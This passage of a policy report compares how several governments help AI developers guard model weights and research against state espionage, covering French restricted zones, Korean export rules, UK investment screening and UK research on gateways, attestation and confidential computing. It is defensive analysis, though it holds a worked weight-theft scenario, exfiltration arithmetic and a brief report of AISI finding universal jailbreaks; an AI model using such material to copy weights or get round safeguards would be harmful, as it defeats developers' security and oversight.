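The developer can reduce these risks without turning the operators away. Much of the evidence of an intrusion is in logs and network records, and the developer could copy these to a separate system for the operators to study. Its own engineers could run the cluster while the operators tell them where to look. It could keep the checkpoints encrypted and hold the keys itself, although this does not protect weights while the chips are using them. Afterwards, it could change every password and rebuild the machines the operators used.

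A developer that invites CSE can make these terms part of its request. In Australia, the government sets any conditions on ASD's access, and the developer may have 24 hours to suggest some. The developer would do better to draft them before an incident, because an engineer who has just found an unknown program will not have time to negotiate.

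## Government control of staff access and technology transfer

A researcher who knows how a company trains its best model can take that knowledge to a foreign rival without copying a file, and a search of the company's servers would not detect it. Some governments therefore restrict who can enter laboratories and which technologies or companies can be sold abroad. French officials can bar a person from a private laboratory. South Korea restricts the export and foreign takeover of technologies on an official list. The UK leaves hiring mostly to employers, but ministers can block the sale of an AI developer.

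### How a French laboratory becomes a restricted zone

France protects its scientific and technical potential through a scheme known by its French initials, PPST. The scheme's strongest tool is the restricted zone (zone à régime restrictif, or ZRR), an enclosed area that nobody may enter without authorisation. The government set out the detailed rules in its *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025).

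A private company joins by signing an agreement with the ministry that knows its field best, which for an AI developer would probably be the economy ministry. Creating a zone then takes five steps:

1. The ministry scores the laboratory from 0 to 3 on each of four risks: that someone could use its knowledge to harm France's economy, strengthen a foreign army, spread weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism.
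2. If the total is above zero, the laboratory becomes a "protected unit" and the ministry can consider a zone.
3. The company sends in an application. Officials may inspect the site first, but they need the company's permission to enter.
4. The SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, checks that no other ministry already has a zone there and adds it to a register that is closed to the public.
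5. The minister signs an order and sends it to the company. The order does not appear in the official gazette, but the company has to put up signs at every entrance.

Although joining is voluntary, the minister alone decides whether to create a zone, and the company must accept the decision. If the company ignores requests for paperwork, the minister can go ahead without it. Some companies may have little choice about joining, because the state can make a zone a condition of a public grant or of its approval for a foreign investor.

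A score for economic value alone can be enough to qualify, so an AI developer could qualify because rivals want its secrets, even if no hospital or power station depends on its models. British rules on critical infrastructure have no equivalent test. The French state sets no technical standard for physical protection, so the company chooses its own locks and badge readers and presumably pays for them.

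### Screening a new researcher

Suppose a developer in Paris has a zone around its model-training team and wants to hire a researcher from abroad. The researcher fills in a form, and the company forwards it to the ministry, where a senior security official gives an opinion. The official can request a background inquiry by the DGSI, France's domestic security service, and can also ask about the researcher's foreign travel over the past five years and the nationality of their parents and spouse.

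The ministry has two months to reply. Under the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024), in force since January 2025, silence counts as an unfavourable opinion, and the company then has to refuse the researcher. The company can also refuse someone the ministry has approved. An application also counts as refused if the company has not answered the researcher within three months of receiving it. The researcher needs the authorisation before signing an employment contract.

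A favourable opinion can come with conditions, such as no access to certain equipment. Authorisations last up to five years, and the holder must report new ties to foreign organisations, including grants and prizes. Logging in to the zone's network from elsewhere counts as access, so the rules apply to a contractor who maintains the cluster from another country. People who already worked in the laboratory when it became a zone initially get a favourable opinion automatically, which the minister can reverse at any time.

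A rejected researcher is not told why, and the company cannot explain the decision because it learns only whether the inquiry's conclusion was favourable. The researcher has two months to ask for a review or go to an administrative court, but has to guess which fact to dispute.

The ministry is more lenient towards research partnerships with foreign organisations. A private company has to submit them for approval only if its agreement with the ministry requires it. The ministry also has two months to examine these, but they are approved if it doesn't reply in time. A ministry too overworked to reply would therefore refuse people access but approve partnerships.

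### Penalties and the two security agencies

Anyone who enters a zone without authorisation risks six months in prison and a fine of €7,500. A company that breaks the rules, for example by letting someone in unchecked, can be fined at most €1,500 per breach, which would not worry a large AI developer. Officials are supposed to involve prosecutors only after the company has had time to comply and made no progress.

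The penalties for passing on secrets are much heavier. Someone who gives a foreign power or a foreign company information that could harm France's fundamental interests faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of €225,000. In a case like that of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, a French prosecutor might only have to prove that a foreign company received the information and that the harm could be serious, without proving any intention to benefit a foreign government.

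The DGSI investigates applicants, teaches laboratory managers how foreign services obtain knowledge, and can check a zone's protection if the ministry asks. Companies must report incidents to the DGSI quickly. ANSSI, the national cyber agency, defines the computer security measures, must be told about major incidents, and can help companies directly. Its guide *Protection numérique du potentiel scientifique et technique de la nation* explains how to protect the data in restricted zones.

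### Refusals in France and the scheme's critics

Agnès Romatet-Espagne, a director at the SGDSN, told a parliamentary committee that France had about 1,500 zones in public and private organisations by May 2026, and that officials refused 2% of applications (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026). She said the refusals were concentrated among certain nationalities, which she declined to name. She thought this was reasonable for laboratories with information critical to national security, and defended the scheme mainly as a deterrent.

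She may be right about deterrence, since a spy who expects an inquiry may not apply. But a refusal rate doesn't measure deterrence, how many of the rejected applicants were spies, or how many spies got in. In spring 2026 the National Assembly rejected *Amendement n°636* (Bénard, Bourouaha and colleagues, 2026), which would have made the government report on the zones' growth, criteria and effects on staff.

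The amendment's sponsors relied on a trade union's report that Inria, the national computer science institute, planned to turn all its research centres into zones during 2026. If Inria does this, the scheme will cover many of the laboratories where French AI developers look for recruits and partners.

In an open letter, *De la PPST des laboratoires publics de recherche en informatique*, Jézéquel (2019) accepted that the threat was real and that restricted zones probably worked for nuclear and military laboratories, but argued that they were completely unsuitable for public computer science. In *ZRR*, Rossano (2025), a union official, complained of intrusive inquiries into employees' lives and of refused hires.

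At the May hearing, the opposition deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin described a researcher in Bordeaux who had been shut out of a zone without explanation. He said the only plausible reason was her involvement in a legal environmental movement. Romatet-Espagne did not discuss the case but said the procedure allowed appeals. Appeals are of little use if the researcher never learns why she was shut out.

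### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act focuses on the technology, wherever it is. The industry minister publishes a list of "national core technologies", which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as having great value or growth potential. According to Asialaw, the list covers technologies that could damage national security and the economy if leaked abroad. It had 75 entries in 13 fields before a revision in July 2024.

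The entries tend to be narrow, such as the design and manufacture of particular generations of memory chip, and it is unclear whether any covers the training of general AI models. If none does, a Korean developer's model weights get only the weaker protection given to ordinary trade secrets, although the Act gives its strongest protection to the technology in the memory chips that store them.

Until recently, a company could avoid these duties by never asking whether its technology was on the list. Under amendments passed in December 2024, the authorities can require a company to have its technology classified, and the owner of a listed technology must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*.

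What happens when the owner wants to sell or transfer a listed technology abroad depends on who paid for the research:

- If the state funded it, the company needs the minister's approval.
- If the company paid for it, the company must notify the minister, who can stop the export if it would seriously affect national security.

Similar rules apply when a foreign buyer wants to take over the company. A developer that trained its model with a government grant could therefore face stricter controls than a rival with the same technology but private investors.

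The National Intelligence Service, South Korea's main spy agency, supports the ministry. A company that discovers a leak of core technology must tell both and can ask for help. The ministry can also ask the intelligence service to look into exports made without approval. Police and prosecutors handle criminal cases.

### Korean penalties and the Samsung case

Leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. On 22 July 2025, a new law raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion (roughly $4.5 million), according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). The law also made convictions easier. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the leaker intended the technology to be used abroad, but now they only have to prove that the leaker knew it would be.

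The Korea Times (2024) reported that the government had proposed tougher punishment because the authorities were catching more people stealing technology for Chinese and other foreign firms. Police handled 27 cases of overseas leaks in 2024, the most so far, and eight in the first half of 2025. These figures depend partly on how hard the police look for leaks, and the police had just announced a 100-day crackdown.

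Courts had often been lenient. Of 33 first-instance verdicts under the Act in 2021, 20 were acquittals and only two led to immediate prison terms, according to prosecution figures that a Korean business federation published in 2023.

In a more recent case, however, a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung Electronics manager to seven years in prison in February 2025 for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker he had joined in about 2016. By then, CXMT was China's leading maker of memory chips. The sentence may discourage other engineers from doing the same, but it came about nine years too late to keep the technology in South Korea. An AI developer's secrets would probably be out of date well before such a trial ended.

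### Investment screening in the UK

British AI developers choose how to screen their own staff and can ask the NPSA for advice. The state vets people who work with government secrets. Some foreign researchers need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can get a visa, but this mainly affects universities.

Ministers have much more control over who owns a developer. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers need approval before they complete certain deals in sensitive parts of the economy. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act notifiable acquisition specification of qualifying entities regulations* lists AI as one of these. Buyers need approval when their stake rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* (2026). They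 also need it when they gain the right to pass or block company resolutions.

Ministers can choose to examine smaller stakes and deals that involve only technology. The first deal they blocked under the Act, in 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

In March 2026 the UK government decided to narrow the AI category. Off-the-shelf AI will no longer trigger the duty to notify, which will apply mainly to companies that develop or modify advanced AI, according to the government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. This should leave officials more time for companies whose model weights and methods a foreign state might want. The government planned to put the change into law later that year.

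Investment screening protects a company from an owner who would be entitled to see its secrets, but it is less effective before the deal closes. *Secure Innovation* describes a British engineering company that trained its overseas buyer while the sale was pending. Ministers can issue an interim order to stop this kind of sharing during a review, but only if they know about the deal in time.

### A developer that recruits worldwide

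Suppose a 300-person AI developer could be based in France, where its work is in a restricted zone; in South Korea, where its technology is listed; or in the UK, where it counts as an advanced AI company.

| Event | France | South Korea | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hires a researcher from abroad | The ministry can block access to the zone, and so the job | The company decides | The company decides, subject to visa rules |
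| A foreign investor buys 30% | The economy minister must approve an investor from outside Europe | The minister gets involved if the stake brings control | The government must approve |
| It licenses its training method to a foreign company | The ministry examines the deal if its agreement with the company requires this; export controls may also apply | The minister must approve if the state funded the research, and otherwise the company gives notice | Ministers can examine and block the deal |

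Only France screens the developer's new staff, and it can use information that no employer has. The DGSI may know, for example, that an applicant's former institute works for a foreign army or that a referee is an intelligence officer. The draft SL5 standard left open whether a company's own vetting could replace a state security clearance. The French scheme offers some of the government information that such vetting lacks.

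Screening would still miss spies whose record and nationality raise no suspicion. Like any check at hiring, it would also miss people whom a foreign service recruits later. The duty to report new foreign ties helps with honest employees, but a recruited employee will not report their tie to the foreign service. Screening also does not stop hackers.

Offices abroad cause another problem. If researchers in Paris, London and San Francisco share training code, the developer can keep the code in the French zone and get authorisation for every foreign colleague who logs in. Or it can keep a second copy outside France, where a spy could reach it without passing any French checks.

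#### Departing experts

Screening new arrivals does not stop people from taking knowledge with them when they leave. The draft of the military planning law that France adopted in August 2026 required a small number of researchers in the most sensitive fields to get permission before working abroad. Romatet-Espagne told deputies that foreign organisations were recruiting top experts, often near the end of their careers, for their knowledge and contacts.

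Under the draft, employers would propose names and the minister would make the final choice. An advisory council on higher education voted 53 to 6 against the relevant articles, according to the academics' union SNESUP (2026). The union considered the articles a threat to academic freedom and free movement.

This kind of rule could delay a senior AI researcher's move to a foreign rival until some of the researcher's knowledge was out of date. It could also make the best researchers reluctant to join an AI developer covered by it. It would not stop a researcher from describing a training method over the phone while waiting for permission to move.

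#### Delay

If the developer hires 40 people a year into its French zone and each waits the full two months, it loses up to 80 months of work. A researcher who also has an offer from California may take it rather than wait. At the national refusal rate of 2%, officials would reject about one of the 40.

The developer can reduce the delay by applying early and letting new staff start on work outside the zone. It can also limit the zone to the weights and the most valuable code, and under the French rules a zone should be no larger than necessary. But staff inside a small zone will talk to colleagues outside it, for example at lunch, and much of what a spy wants to know comes up in such conversations.

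#### Discrimination

Officials can reasonably consider nationality, because some governments put pressure on researchers abroad through their relatives at home. But if officials judge mostly by nationality, a foreign intelligence service can learn to recruit people of other nationalities, while honest researchers lose jobs. Some of those researchers may then join a laboratory in the country that France was worried about.

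The case for state vetting is therefore strongest for the few dozen people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them. For everyone else, the developer's own checks and limits on access would cost less and exclude fewer innocent people.

France could also make refusals fairer without publishing intelligence. In some British cases involving secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer sees the evidence and challenges it on the person's behalf. A similar lawyer could tell a French court if the DGSI had confused two people with the same name, a mistake the researcher has no way of discovering.

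## Public research on protecting model weights in the UK

Advice, warnings, legal duties and visits by state operators mostly rely on protection that is already on sale. Some of the protection an AI developer would need against a top-tier state is not, as RAND concluded in 2024. The developer's own government can also help by organising research to invent it, a form of help outside the usual six.

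On 29 January 2026 the UK's science ministry (DSIT), AISI and the NCSC announced a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure, meaning the computers and networks on which developers train and run advanced models. They began with a call for information, open until 28 February, in which they asked companies and universities what threatens model weights, which technologies might protect them, how much those technologies would slow systems down, and who would buy the technologies.

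A lack of buyers may be the main reason the market has not solved this already. Few companies hold weights that a foreign state would spend years trying to steal, so a firm that designed a new kind of secure gateway for AI clusters might find only five customers. The British state also has relevant experience, because its armed forces and intelligence agencies have long had to connect secret networks to less secret ones.

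### Controlled gateways

An organisation can keep its secrets on an inner network with no direct connection to the internet. Staff still have to move files in and out, so they use a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway between networks of different trust levels. A simple one lets data through in only one direction. A more complex one opens each file, checks it against rules, rebuilds it in a safe format and passes on only the rebuilt copy.

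An AI developer could keep its weights on the inner network and its email and laptops on the outer one. Code and training data would go in through the gateway, and only small items, such as test results and the model's answers, would come out. A spy who took over an engineer's laptop with a phishing email would have no direct route to the weights.

The main drawback for the developer would be delay, because researchers change their code many times a day and every transfer would have to pass a check. A training run may also need many terabytes of data, so the government wants to know how to adapt these gateways to AI without slowing the work too much.

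A gateway can also cap outgoing data, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. If the gateway is the only way out and a thief can use its whole capacity, the time needed to copy a model's weights is their size divided by the cap. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill one terabyte.

The cap also limits legitimate use. If a token is about four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, each user needs 200 bytes a second.

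| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Users the model can answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 500,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 500 |

A cap high enough to serve a popular chatbot would therefore let a thief steal the weights in an afternoon. A cap works much better for an unreleased model that a few hundred researchers are testing.

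A clever thief would first shrink the file to 250 gigabytes by storing each number in half a byte, often with only a modest loss of quality. At one megabyte a second, the theft would then take about three days, but using the gateway's whole capacity would block everyone else's work and be noticed. Using only a tenth of the capacity would stretch the theft of the smaller file to 29 days, a delay that helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic.

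### Proof of what a machine is running

Suppose an intruder replaces a server's start-up software with a version that secretly copies everything the server loads. The machine behaves normally, so the engineers suspect nothing. Attestation, which means evidence that a machine is running only approved software, should expose the change:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next layer before running it.
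2. A security chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. A separate computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved versions.
4. If they match, the machine receives the key that decrypts the weights. If they do not, it gets no key.

The government wants attestation to cover the weights too, so that a developer would know if someone had swapped in an altered model.

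The main burden is effort, because every software update changes the fingerprints and somebody has to approve each new version. On a research cluster, that could happen several times a day. A machine will still pass the check if the approved software contains a flaw or if a disloyal engineer has got malicious code approved.

### Encryption while the chips are working

Developers can already encrypt weights in storage and in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and anyone who controls the server can then read them from its memory. In a rented data centre, this could include the cloud company's administrators and any spy who had recruited one.

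Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from its administrators. In 2024, researchers tested it on an Nvidia H100 chip and measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical chatbot queries, mainly from moving data between the server's main processor and the AI chip. Training may slow down more because it spreads a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

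Confidential computing is also imperfect. A spy can sometimes work out secrets from a chip's timing or power use, a method known as a side-channel attack. In October 2025 researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to servers' memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key could make a tampered machine look approved. The attack requires physical access to the server, so servers that use confidential computing still need guards and locked doors.

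The programme may also look at cryptography that lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. This would be safer still, but it has so far been much too slow for everyday use with large models.

### Weights that are useless when copied

Digital rights management ties a file, such as a film or e-book, to approved devices. It often fails for films because the viewer owns the device and has plenty of time to take it apart. An AI developer has an easier job because it chooses the machines that run its model.

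In its response to the call, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes confidential computing, proposed keeping the weights encrypted in storage and giving the key only to a machine that had passed attestation. An engineer who copied the encrypted file onto a memory card would not be able to use it.

In this design, the limits on copying depend on both attestation and confidential computing, so a serious flaw in one brand of chip could defeat all three protections at once. The developer also has to keep its key system running, because no machine could load the model without it. Researchers would need permission to try the weights in experimental software.

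### Monitoring the links between chips

The chips in a training cluster exchange data over high-speed links that ordinary security tools were not designed to monitor. An intruder who controlled one machine could use these links to reach others, or to gather the pieces of a model in one place before sending them out. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second can move a terabyte in 20 seconds.

If 10,000 chips each had such a link, recording all the traffic would produce up to 500 terabytes of data a second. A monitoring system would have to keep only summaries, such as which machine contacted which, when, and how much data moved. A long training run follows a regular pattern, so an unusual transfer should stand out. Research is less regular, so analysts would spend much of their time on false alarms caused by colleagues' experiments. Monitoring may also slow the links if the equipment has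 to inspect traffic as it passes.

None of these five measures stops distillation, which the government listed separately, under defences against queries that reveal information about a model. The consortium accepted that nobody can fully prevent distillation, but said that extracting a model through queries is slow, while copying a machine's memory reproduces the model perfectly.

### The published responses

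The Confidential Computing Consortium argued that today's controls leave a "trust gap" between the company that owns a model and the cloud company that owns the computers. Encryption in storage, access rules and monitoring help against outsiders. But a developer mostly relies on contracts and certificates for protection against the cloud company's own administrators, and these offer no technical proof of what happens on the machine. The consortium also wanted one format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia hardware, so that a developer using several of them would not need a separate checking system for each.

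It named likely buyers, including defence bodies, healthcare organisations and companies with valuable weights. It gave no figures for cost or lost speed, although the government had asked about both.

HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes that pay outside researchers for finding security flaws, recommended more of these schemes and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. These measures might help researchers find a flaw in a gateway, but the company said little about weights.

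Both organisations recommended what they promote or sell, so their agreement with the government's list is weaker evidence in its favour. The government said it might publish a short summary of the responses but seems not to have done so. The views of developers and cloud companies, which would have to work with the slower machines, are therefore mostly unknown.

### Money and pilots since February

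The government said the responses would shape "near-term technical pilot activity", including tests in a controlled environment. By early December there was no public sign of a pilot, a contract or a result. The ministry that launched the programme had also lost responsibility for AI policy. A letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that by September the AI minister was working in the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

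DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, included £18 million for related research on hardware security, in areas such as memory protection. The plan highlights CHERI, a British design that makes the processor enforce limits on which parts of memory a program may use. This blocks a common way of taking over a computer, in which the attacker tricks a program into reading or writing outside those limits. CHERI would not stop someone authorised to open the weights from stealing them. It is unclear whether any of the £18 million will go to the secure AI infrastructure programme.

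The money already delivered for advanced computing hardware includes support for research into more secure AI hardware, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (8 December 2026).

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a separate government-backed partnership, has looked for ways to sign weights cryptographically so that users can tell whether anyone has tampered with a model. A signature would reveal changes to the weights but would not keep them secret. Plexal, a company that helps run the laboratory, has worked with Cisco to offer funding for projects that include confidential computing for AI agents.

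Research grants can be small compared with the cost of AI computing. AISI's Challenge Fund, a £5 million scheme for AI security research in general, offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At $2 per chip per hour, the largest grant would rent a 10,000-chip cluster for about half a day. A university could use that money to test a gateway on a few dozen chips, but it could not test it at full scale unless a developer or the government lent it a cluster.

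### AISI's tests of safeguards

AISI's better-known security work with developers deals with the misuse of models rather than the theft of their weights. AISI's specialists try to get round safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from, for example, helping a customer build a weapon, and tell the developer how they did it. Anthropic and OpenAI take part voluntarily and have shared unpublished details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

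AISI found "universal jailbreaks" in every system it had tested by the time of its first trends report, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. These techniques defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Some systems had become much harder to break, particularly on biological misuse.

A model that passed every AISI test could still become dangerous if someone stole it, because a thief can remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights perfectly would also not stop a paying customer from using deceptive prompts to get around those safeguards.

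Testing can create a new route to the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study funded by Google, lists the risks of letting private evaluators examine a model, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model poses much less risk than one who can inspect the weights. The study leaves out government regulators, but a foreign intelligence service would have similar reasons to target AISI, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI could be an early user of the programme's methods.

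### The voluntary code on AI cyber security

The UK government's voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI now gives developers instructions they can follow. techUK's *Government responds to call for views* lists its 13 principles, which include tracking and protecting assets, securing infrastructure and checking suppliers. After consultation, the government added a principle on the end of a model's life, which covers the transfer and disposal of models and training data. Disposal matters because an old copy of the weights forgotten on a retired server is an easier target for a spy than the developer's new cluster.

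The code has since become the basis for a standard, EN 304 223, from the European telecoms standards body ETSI. Narayan told Parliament in June that the government was also working on a way to assess whether organisations meet it (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Such an assessment would help customers compare developers' security.

But the government describes the code as a baseline, and the standard applies to organisations of every kind. A developer could follow both and still be far from able to stop a top-tier state. The research programme is supposed to fill some of that gap, and its findings could eventually go into a stricter standard for the few companies that need one.

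### A call without contracts

The most obvious criticism of the programme is that the government asked for ideas without offering to buy any. The call was explicitly "not a procurement or funding competition". Respondents had five pages, plus optional annexes, and could not include classified or sensitive security details. Their submissions might also be released under freedom of information law, so a company with a promising design had good reason to describe it vaguely.

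It was still sensible to ask developers first, because officials who bought a gateway without consulting them might have chosen one that halved the speed of training, and no developer would have used it. The delay since then is harder to defend. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and a new chip usually takes several years to design and manufacture. Gateways and monitoring software could be ready sooner, but only if someone tests them soon.

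A useful pilot would let a skilled team attack a cluster with and without each measure, then report how long the team took to extract the weights and how much each measure slowed the cluster. Developers could use those figures to decide which measures were worth installing.

The government could also be the first customer. The hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer for public research, and DSIT says public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance. If the government required attestation and confidential computing in that machine, suppliers would have a reason to make them work well together.

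Even if the research succeeded, developers would decide whether to use it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The public would fund the research, but developers would have to buy the equipment and lose some speed, so a developer in a close race might not adopt any of the results.

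### Dependence on American companies

The largest developers run their models mainly on American-owned infrastructure, which the British government cannot redesign. Narayan acknowledged in February that US companies provide most frontier models. Oxford researchers told parliamentarians that the UK hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it (University of Oxford, *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, 2026). Ministers do not plan to exclude foreign suppliers. They choose suppliers on value, security and performance, according to a parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

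This objection is weaker for research than for regulation, because a good design can spread without legal power. If a British pilot showed that a monitoring method worked, an American cloud company could install it in Texas. Arm, which is based in Cambridge, designs technology used in many AI chips and could build in protections that would reach developers everywhere. According to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), AISI will also help shape technical standards internationally.

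American ownership also makes confidential computing more useful. A British developer that rents machines from an American cloud company could use it to hide its weights from that company's staff. The developer would still have to trust whoever made the chips and signed their attestation keys, today usually Nvidia, Intel or AMD. A foreign government could also still order the cloud company to switch the machines off.

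To reduce that dependence, the UK is paying for models of its own. Cosine, a company backed by the government's £500 million sovereign AI programme, is training a coding model for users in defence, finance and critical infrastructure, according to *UK Sovereign AI*, a University of Bristol guest article. If the model succeeds, foreign intelligence services will want its weights too. Cosine would be an obvious partner for a pilot. The government already has a stake in its success, and the company is much smaller than the American developers, so it is less able to pay for this research itself.

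## Which arrangement suits AI developers in each country

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. Israel has AI21 Labs and an office of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). These five developers have different owners, work in different countries and hold secrets of very different value, so they do not all need the same help from the state.

### Five developers and their governments

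Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and most of DeepMind's staff now work outside Britain. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* puts the workforce at about 4,000, with 56% in North America and 26%, or roughly 1,000 people, in Northern Europe, presumably most of them in London. Google planned to move its London researchers into a new 11-storey building at King's Cross from summer 2026, according to BIG's *Google names new London headquarters ‘Platform 37’* (2026). DeepMind also promised to open an automated research laboratory in the UK in 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

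DeepMind's best-known security tie to the British state is with the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company agreed to exchange more technical information with AISI about what frontier models can do, including emerging security risks. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes joint research on safety and security. This work on models is separate from protecting DeepMind against espionage.

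SSI is an American company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. It has raised $7 billion and has just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of this came from Nvidia, and that SSI will use Nvidia's chips to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The headline of Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) indicates that Nvidia also got a look at SSI's research. SSI has no publicly known security arrangement with the Israeli government.

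AI21 Labs has much less to steal than it once did. In May 2026 it cut its staff from about 180 to 70, after talks about a sale to the cloud company Nebius collapsed (Calcalist, *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*). It has stopped selling its language models separately and now focuses on software that makes AI agents work better (Ynetnews, *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*). The remaining researchers still improve its model algorithms (Globes, *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*). In July one of the three founders, Amnon Shashua, said he would leave the company and its board (אורבך, 2026, *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*).

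Cohere, a Canadian company, agreed terms in September 2026 to combine with Aleph Alpha of Germany (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The combined firm would have more than 1,000 staff, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Schwarz, a German retail group, has pledged €500 million. Regulators had yet to approve the deal in September. The Canadian government has subsidised Cohere's computing and agreed to explore using its tools in public services, but neither arrangement was about protecting the company from espionage.

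Mistral is still independent, and raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion. The French armed forces have an agreement to use its models. The register of restricted zones is secret, so outsiders cannot look up whether Mistral's laboratories include one. A visitor could tell from the signs at the door.

None of the five seems to have said publicly where it keeps the weights of its most advanced models. Google trained an early version of Gemini across several of its own data centres without naming them, and Mistral has been setting up a computing centre south of Paris, but neither fact shows where the weights are kept. The secrecy is sensible because an address would help a spy, but it also means outsiders cannot tell which government could protect the weights.

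Mistral and AI21 have published the weights of many of their models, so protecting those weights from theft hardly matters. Mistral and Cohere also install models on customers' own computers, so a spy might steal a copy from a customer, such as a bank, with weaker security than the developer's. At these companies, the state should worry most about the theft of unreleased models and training methods.

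### One theft in five stages

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the weights of an unreleased model. Over two months, an officer posing as a recruiter befriends an engineer and learns which outside firm maintains the software that assigns work to the developer's chips. The service breaks into that firm and hides a program in the software's next update, which lets it into the training cluster. It spends three weeks finding the weights and copies them in an afternoon. An analyst at the developer notices the transfer six days later.

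The table assumes that the developer has joined every voluntary scheme open to it in that country.

| Stage | UK | Israel | France | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to the engineer | NPSA advice on false profiles; MI5 may warn the company | Shin Bet can investigate; the INCD deals only with computers | Staff in a restricted zone must report new foreign ties | CSIS can describe the approach, but needs the minister's approval to name the engineer | *Secure Innovation* advice, shared with the UK |
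| Compromised supplier | Voluntary Cyber Essentials; under the Bill, larger IT providers must warn customers | The INCD can give orders to a digital supplier during a severe attack | A contractor needs authorisation to log in to the zone | CSIS can name a foreign supplier, but a Canadian one only with the minister's approval | Orders to the supplier only if it is responsible for critical infrastructure |
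| Entry to the cluster | Early Warning, if the traffic involves a registered address | Hotline advice, once the developer suspects something | ANSSI's computer security rules for the zone | CSE's monitoring tools, if the developer is designated and has asked for them | ASD can enter a covered cluster as a last resort |
| Copying of the weights | Research, but no product yet | Nothing specific | The threat of a long prison sentence | The same monitoring tools | Nothing fast enough |
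| Response | NCSC advice; the developer hires a response firm | Hotline help, and possibly orders | ANSSI can help directly | CSE operators, on written request | Orders, then ASD operators if those fail |

All five states are weakest at the copying stage. Copying takes a few hours and happens inside the developer's own network, so the developer's limits on outgoing data matter much more than anything officials could do in that time.

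States can help a company most at the start of an espionage operation. The false recruiter may have been under surveillance for months, and only an intelligence agency would know that. The agency may also have found the same supplier's software at another victim. A phone call from the agency in the first month would take little effort and could end the operation. Australia's strongest powers, however, apply only once an incident has happened or is likely.

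The French scheme looks poor here because the engineer passed the screening years ago. It would work better if the foreign service had sent its own officer to apply for a job. This, or something close to it, does happen. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had been targeted "by individuals seeking employment under false identities". A company can phone an applicant's references, but it is much harder for it to discover that a foreign ministry set up the phone number.

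The EU's AI Act also applies to any of the five companies that sells a powerful enough model in the EU, so a British or Canadian developer may have to meet a security standard that its own government does not set.

### Whether advice is enough

The argument for leaving security to the developers has four premises:

1. Developers can afford good security.
2. They want it, because a theft would cost them money.
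3. They know their own systems and can act faster than officials.
4. All they lack is an understanding of how spies work, which an agency can supply as advice.

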